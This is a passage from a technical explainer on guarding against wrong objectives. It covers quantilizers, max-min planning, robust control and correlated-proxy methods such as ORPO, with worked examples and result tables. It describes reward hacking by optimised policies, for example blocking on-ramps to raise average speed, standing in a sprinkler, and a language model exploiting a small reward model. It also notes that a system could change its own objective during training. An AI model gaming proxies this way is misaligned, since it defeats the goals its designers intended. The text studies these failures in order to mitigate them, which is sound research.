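All these hedges limit departures from the reference, so they can't help if the reference itself is dangerous. If the people it copies cause a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, the bound for a 0.001-quantilizer allows a disaster every time. Rare dangers are also hard to measure. A thousand harmless demonstrations can't rule out an action that people take once in 10,000 decisions, and a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could take that action as often as once in 100.

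*When to use quantilization* replies that people who write a reward function may forget some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. It adds that without such an assumption, no method can guarantee good performance. The reply is more convincing for common mistakes than for rare ones, where a factor of $1/q$ matters most.

Another reply is that designers can choose the reference. They only have to vouch for its average hidden harm, not for every action in it, and they can leave out kinds of action they distrust. MIRI describes a version in which the designer requires low impact only within a specified domain. MIRI also considers the objection that a system that seeks only a good-enough result might build a maximiser to do the work. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if building a maximiser is very rare in the reference.

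A more cautious reference has a downside when the proxy is right, because the limit applies to good actions too. If engineers would produce an excellent design once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer builds it at most once in 100,000, even if the proxy correctly gives it the top score. The same problem appears in Huang and colleagues' coverage condition, where $C$ is very large when the reference rarely produces the answers the user wants.

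## Planning for the worst among several models

The hedges in the previous section limit how far a policy can move from a reference. A planner can also list the models that might be true and choose the decision whose worst result across the list is best. The list is the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$, and the choice is the *max-min* decision:

$$\max_a\ \min_{m\in\mathcal U}\ V(a,m).$$

Here $V(a,m)$ is the value of decision $a$ if model $m$ is true. The set can contain possible facts, probability distributions or objectives.

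### The price of a larger set

A shop has to order ski jackets before winter. Each jacket costs 40, sells for 100 and is worth nothing in spring. The shop estimates an 80% chance that customers will want 100 jackets, a 15% chance of 60 and a 5% chance of 20. The max-min order always equals the lowest demand in the set, because each extra jacket would lose 40 in the worst case.

| Demands in the set | Order | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 60 | Profit if demand is 20 | Expected profit |
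|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6,000 | 2,000 | −2,000 | 5,000 |
| 60 and 100 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | −400 | 3,400 |
| 20, 60 and 100 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Adding a demand of 60 to the set cuts the largest possible loss from 2,000 to 400 and the expected profit from 5,000 to 3,400. Adding a demand of 20 rules out a loss but lowers the expected profit to 1,200.

In 2004, the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called the value a planner gives up for protection the *price of robustness*. Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kg, and each parcel is labeled 10 kg but could be up to 2 kg heavier or lighter. A driver who trusts the labels loads 100 parcels and has about an even chance of overloading the van. A driver who plans for every parcel to be 2 kg too heavy loads only 83. Bertsimas and Sim reduced this kind of loss by assuming that only a limited number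 of quantities go wrong at once.

Planning for at most 30 such parcels allows a load of 94. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of overloading the van is below 1%, so leaving out 6 parcels instead of 17 gives nearly full protection. The calculation fails if one faulty scale weighed all the parcels, since the errors would then be in the same direction.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* uses a set of probability distributions instead of a set of single outcomes. Suppose the shop thinks its probabilities are roughly right, but that up to a share $\delta$ of the total probability might belong to a different level of demand. In the worst case, that share belongs to a demand of 20 instead of 100. With $\delta=0.1$, an order of 100 still has an expected profit of at least 4,200, compared with 3,000 for an order of 60. The order of 100 remains the best choice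 until $\delta$ reaches 0.4, and an order of 20 becomes best only at 0.55. This set leads to a larger order than the set of all three demands because none of its distributions makes a bad winter certain.

### When every model may be wrong

Economists who study central banks apply max-min to models that they use but do not believe. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe a decision-maker who has one approximating model and fears that the data come from some distortion of it. They limit the distortions by relative entropy, which is another name for KL divergence, and treat the decision as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the distortion. In a common version of this game, the opponent pays a price for distorting the model:

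$$\min_p\ \mathbb E_p[u]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),\qquad\text{with the solution}\quad p\;\propto\;p_0\,e^{-u/\theta}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the approximating model and $u$ is the decision's payoff in each outcome. A smaller $\theta$ reduces the penalty for distorting the model, so the decision-maker has to be more cautious. The solution has the same form as the KL-penalised policy in the previous section with the sign reversed, because the opponent moves probability towards bad outcomes.

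With $\theta=4{,}000$, a shop that orders 100 jackets has to plan as if the chance that demand is 20 were 23% instead of 5%. For an order of 60 the chance rises to 13%, and for an order of 20 it stays at 5% because every outcome then gives the same profit. The worst model therefore depends on the decision. It also need not belong to the family of models the shop started with, so the method can protect against a misspecified model, as long as that model is not too far from the truth.

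Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish two kinds of doubt. A shop owner with one model for snowy winters and one for dry winters may not know how much weight to give each, or may suspect that neither fits the coming winter, perhaps because a rival has opened next door. Past sales can help with the weights, but they contain no information about the rival. Other theorists had based some well-known axioms on Hansen and Sargent's work on robust control, and the two show that these axioms describe doubt about the weights. They then construct preferences that deal with both doubts. These preferences can penalize each alternative model according to its distance from the original, whereas strict max-min either includes a model at full strength or excludes it.

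### Whether max-min is too cautious

Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, calls such methods "appealing shortcut approximations" to decisions based on Savage's axioms, not improvements on them. Under those axioms, a consistent decision-maker acts as if every possibility had a probability, and maximises the expected value. We can therefore ask which probabilities would make a max-min planner's decision the best on average. For the shop, ordering 20 is best on average only if there is at least a 60% chance that demand will be 20. A shop that puts that chance at 5% would find the order hard to defend.

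*Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* (Kuester and Wieland, 2005) made this check for four models that the European Central Bank used in policy analysis. Full insurance across the four models reduced expected performance only moderately. But the probabilities that would justify it put heavy weight on one model, so a bank that adopted the max-min policy would largely be planning for that model.

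One reply is to choose a smaller set, using data to help set its size. Suppose demand was 20 in just one of the shop's last 20 winters. If the true rate of such winters were 23%, the chance of seeing at most one in 20 would be less than 4%. The shop could reasonably raise $\theta$ above 4,000, until its records no longer easily rule out the model it guards against. This works for dangers that appear in the records, but the records contain little information about the new rival.

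A second reply is that sometimes nobody can defend a probability for each model. But the planner must still decide which models to include, which is also a judgement. Sims's objection is therefore most useful as a test. If the max-min decision reduces average performance only a little, as in the euro-area study, the planner may not need to settle the probabilities. If it gives up three quarters of the expected profit, as an order of 20 does, the planner needs a good reason to take the worst model seriously.

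### A proxy that works under ordinary behaviour

Max-min can also protect against a wrong objective, if the planner can say which true objectives are plausible given the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its answer on how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a score that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is to shorten the total commute, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. But a policy that optimised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

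To define a reasonable proxy, take the proxy reward and the true reward for each state and action. Subtract from each its average under the reference policy, and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the standardised proxy $P$ and the standardised true reward $Z$. The proxy is *correlated* with the true reward if

$$\rho=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[P\,Z]>0.$$

(The papers use $r$ for this correlation, but here $r$ already stands for robustness.) Laidlaw and colleagues say that *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

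This definition excludes scores that never tracked the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount about behaviour absent from the reference. Earlier definitions were too strict for real proxies. Under one of them, a proxy was unhackable only if it was the true reward on a different scale.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure departure from the reference by how often each policy visits a state and takes a given action there. Comparing only the actions can miss large differences. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference had similar action probabilities, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. If $L$ is the new policy's frequency of each state and action divided by the reference's frequency, the departure is

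$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1)^2\big].$$

This is twice the $\chi^2$ divergence in the previous section, where Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half. Let $E$ be the new policy's average standardised proxy reward, so that the reference has $E=0$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(E-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

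Their training method, *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO), therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In theory, the penalty's weight is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. They also prove that penalties based only on action probabilities cannot, in general, give such a bound. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, measuring departure by occupancy or by action probabilities gives the same result.

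They tested the method on five tasks, two of which were traffic and diabetes treatment. In the third, a policy set lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that left out political costs. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes, with a proxy that also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered. In the fifth, a small reward model was the proxy for training a language model, and a larger one supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

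| Task | Reference | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

On every task, optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference, while optimising it with the $\chi^2$ penalty did better. These results use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and a developer with only the proxy could not identify that weight.

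Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy beats the reference on both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy has a bound above zero. A developer who maximises the bound then has no reason to leave the reference, and so avoids harm but misses the improvement.

### The worst true reward that fits the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the definition into an uncertainty set. The set contains every true reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and they look for the policy that does best against the worst member. In standardised units, the lowest possible gain in true reward over the reference is

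$$\rho E-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}.$$

A short derivation shows what the worst member looks like. Split the true reward into a part that the proxy captures and a part $W$ that it misses:

$$Z=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W.$$

Under the reference, $W$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with $P$. The change in behaviour splits in a similar way,

$$L-1=E\,P+D,$$

where $E\,P$ is the shift towards states and actions that the proxy favours. The remainder $D$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance $\chi^2-E^2$. The new policy's average true reward is then

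$$\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[L\,Z]=\rho E+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[D\,W].$$

The last average is lowest when $W$ is exactly opposite to $D$, and then equals $-\sqrt{\chi^2-E^2}$. So in the worst case, the missing part of the true reward is lowest where the policy has increased its visits without a matching gain in the proxy. A policy that raises the proxy with the smallest possible departure has $\chi^2=E^2$ and a guaranteed gain of $\rho E$.

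The table applies the bound to three policies, each optimised harder than the one before. The last column gives Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for comparison.

| $E$ | $\chi^2$ | Gain, $\rho=0.5$ | Gain, $\rho=0.8$ | Gain, $\rho=0.95$ | Earlier bound, $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.73 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 34 | −2.83 | −0.6 | 1.29 | −0.62 |

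With $\rho=0.8$, the proxy score triples from the first policy to the third, while the guaranteed gain falls from 0.5 to −0.6. The third policy may still be better than the reference, because the bound describes only the worst true reward in the set. With $\rho=0.95$, the third policy has the best guarantee, but only slightly better than the second policy's. The right amount of optimisation therefore depends on $\rho$.

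A developer can estimate $\rho$ by collecting true rewards for a sample of the reference's behaviour. If 100 independent examples give a correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the second policy's guarantee drops from 0.4 to less than 0.1. The interval would be wider for 100 examples taken from a single simulation run, because consecutive moments resemble one another.

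### Five experiments

Liu and colleagues trained policies on versions of the same five tasks. Their algorithm estimates $L$ with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference's. They found that the original ORPO trained this network too little, so they also tested ORPO with a better-trained discriminator. The worst-case columns give the estimated lower bound in standard deviations, with the reference at zero. The true rewards for diabetes are in thousands.

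| Task | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, ORPO with better discriminator | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
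| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | not tested | −0.10 |

The max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference on all five tasks, and ORPO did so on four. ORPO earned more than max-min on three tasks, so the extra protection sometimes reduced true reward. In traffic, the max-min policy's improvement over the reference was about a quarter smaller than ORPO's. Max-min had a better worst case than the original ORPO on every task, but on the tomato task, ORPO with the better discriminator had an even better one.

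All the worst cases are below zero, so none of these policies is guaranteed to match the reference. An exact max-min solution could not score below zero, because copying the reference gives $E=0$ and $\chi^2=0$, so the shortfall must come from training or estimation. Maier and colleagues argue that trained systems in general almost never fully satisfy their stated objective, because the network can represent only some policies, the data are finite and the search for the best settings is imperfect. A hedge written into the training objective is subject to the same errors.

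The results also depend heavily on the assumed $\rho$. On four of the tasks, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the max-min policy earned less true reward than the reference in 23 of the 36 cases. Many of these failures were at low $\rho$, where the stronger penalty should have kept the policy close to the reference, which again suggests problems in training. They report choosing $\rho$ by the worst-case score, which a developer can estimate without the true reward. When nothing is known about the correlation, they suggest starting with a value around 0.3 to 0.4, but on the diabetes task the policies trained with both of those values did worse than the reference.

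A smaller set of possible rewards gave a better guarantee. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The policy trained this way had a worst-case gain of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, both above the reference. But the true rewards included features that the proxy lacked, commuting time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic. When the set included those features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantees were positive only because the set left out what the designer had forgotten.

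This version can also help a designer improve the proxy, because the worst-case weights identify the features through which a policy could do the most harm. In traffic, the largest weight was usually on the distance between cars.

### States the reference never visits

The correlation $\rho$ is an average over the reference's behaviour, so the true reward in a state that the reference never visits could be arbitrarily bad without changing $\rho$. The departure $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that visits such a state, and an exact max-min policy would avoid it. It would also avoid an excellent action that the reference never takes, just as a quantilizer does.

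In practice, the algorithm has only a sample of behaviour and can enter such states by mistake. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in states and actions that the discriminator classified as new, and the max-min policy spent none. The worst-case scores in the table exclude this time, although the set allows unlimited harm in those states and actions.

The tomato task shows how much the omission can matter. The max-min policy spent about 0.001% of its time in unvisited territory, and ORPO with the better discriminator spent about 0.003%. The ORPO policy has the better score in the table, but once the omitted time counts, the max-min policy is ahead if the reward in unvisited territory could be worse than about −13,500 standard deviations. Allowing for a reward that low seems absurd for tomatoes, but a power grid simulator might have a few states that bad.

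In the pandemic and diabetes tasks, the discriminator flagged no new states or actions for any policy. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events, so a count of zero is weak evidence that a policy avoided new states and actions.

### Hedging a forecast and hedging a proxy

Like the skier's, these methods start from a fallback of known quality and have a number that sets how far to move away from it.

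| | Forecast | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Baseline algorithm | Reference policy |
| Setting for trust | $\lambda$, smaller for more trust | Penalty weight, smaller for more trust |
| Result when the predictor is right | Consistency | True reward when the proxy is exact |
| Protection when it is wrong | Robustness | Lowest true reward over the uncertainty set |

A fallback that is a baseline algorithm has a proven ratio to the hindsight optimum, while one that is a reference policy is known only to be acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can still limit the distance from the best policy if the reference is close to the best. But a guarantee of doing no worse than a mediocre reference may be worth little.

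Randomising between the fallback and the optimised policy also works differently here than it did for the house seller, who could use it to reach every point on the frontier. If a developer follows the optimised policy with probability $p$ and the reference otherwise, $E$ is multiplied by $p$ and $\chi^2$ by $p^2$, so the guaranteed gain is multiplied by $p$. With $\rho=0.8$, following the third policy in the earlier table a tenth of the time changes its guarantee from −0.6 to −0.06. Mixing reduces the possible harm, but it cannot make a negative guarantee positive. For that, the developer has to choose a policy that departs less from the reference for the same proxy gain.

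A larger difference is that a forecast's error is usually the same for every value of $\lambda$, while the penalty weight determines which of a proxy's flaws affect the result. The earlier calculation of $\lambda$ from a fixed probability $q$ that the forecast is right has no direct equivalent for a proxy, because the chance of a serious error rises with trust in the proxy.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A forecaster who gains from lying can also make errors depend on how much the forecast is trusted, and a performative forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Zhao and colleagues list decision-dependent errors among the open problems for algorithms with predictions. Maier and colleagues note that a system with enough influence on its surroundings could change its own objective during a single training run. Neither kind of bound allows for this.

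Forecasts are also easier to check than proxy rewards. By spring the skier knows how long the season lasted, and a firm with many projects can use such outcomes to learn $\lambda$. A developer may never observe the true reward, or may have to pay people to judge it. Without such judgements, collecting more proxy scores gives no information about $\rho$. Some forecasts can't be checked either. A bank that refuses a loan because it predicts a default never learns whether the borrower would have repaid.

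The skier's bound of $1+1/\lambda$ holds for every forecast and every season, provided that prices stay fixed. This is possible because the skier knows the objective, to spend as little as possible, and lacks only one fact. With a proxy, the objective itself is unknown, so a useful guarantee has to exclude some possible objectives. If a developer assumes $\rho=0.8$ and the correlation is really 0.5, the second policy's guarantee falls from 0.4 to −0.73. A developer who won't assume anything about the true reward can guarantee only the reference's own performance, by copying it exactly. This is equivalent to setting $\lambda=1$ and gives up everything the proxy could have added.
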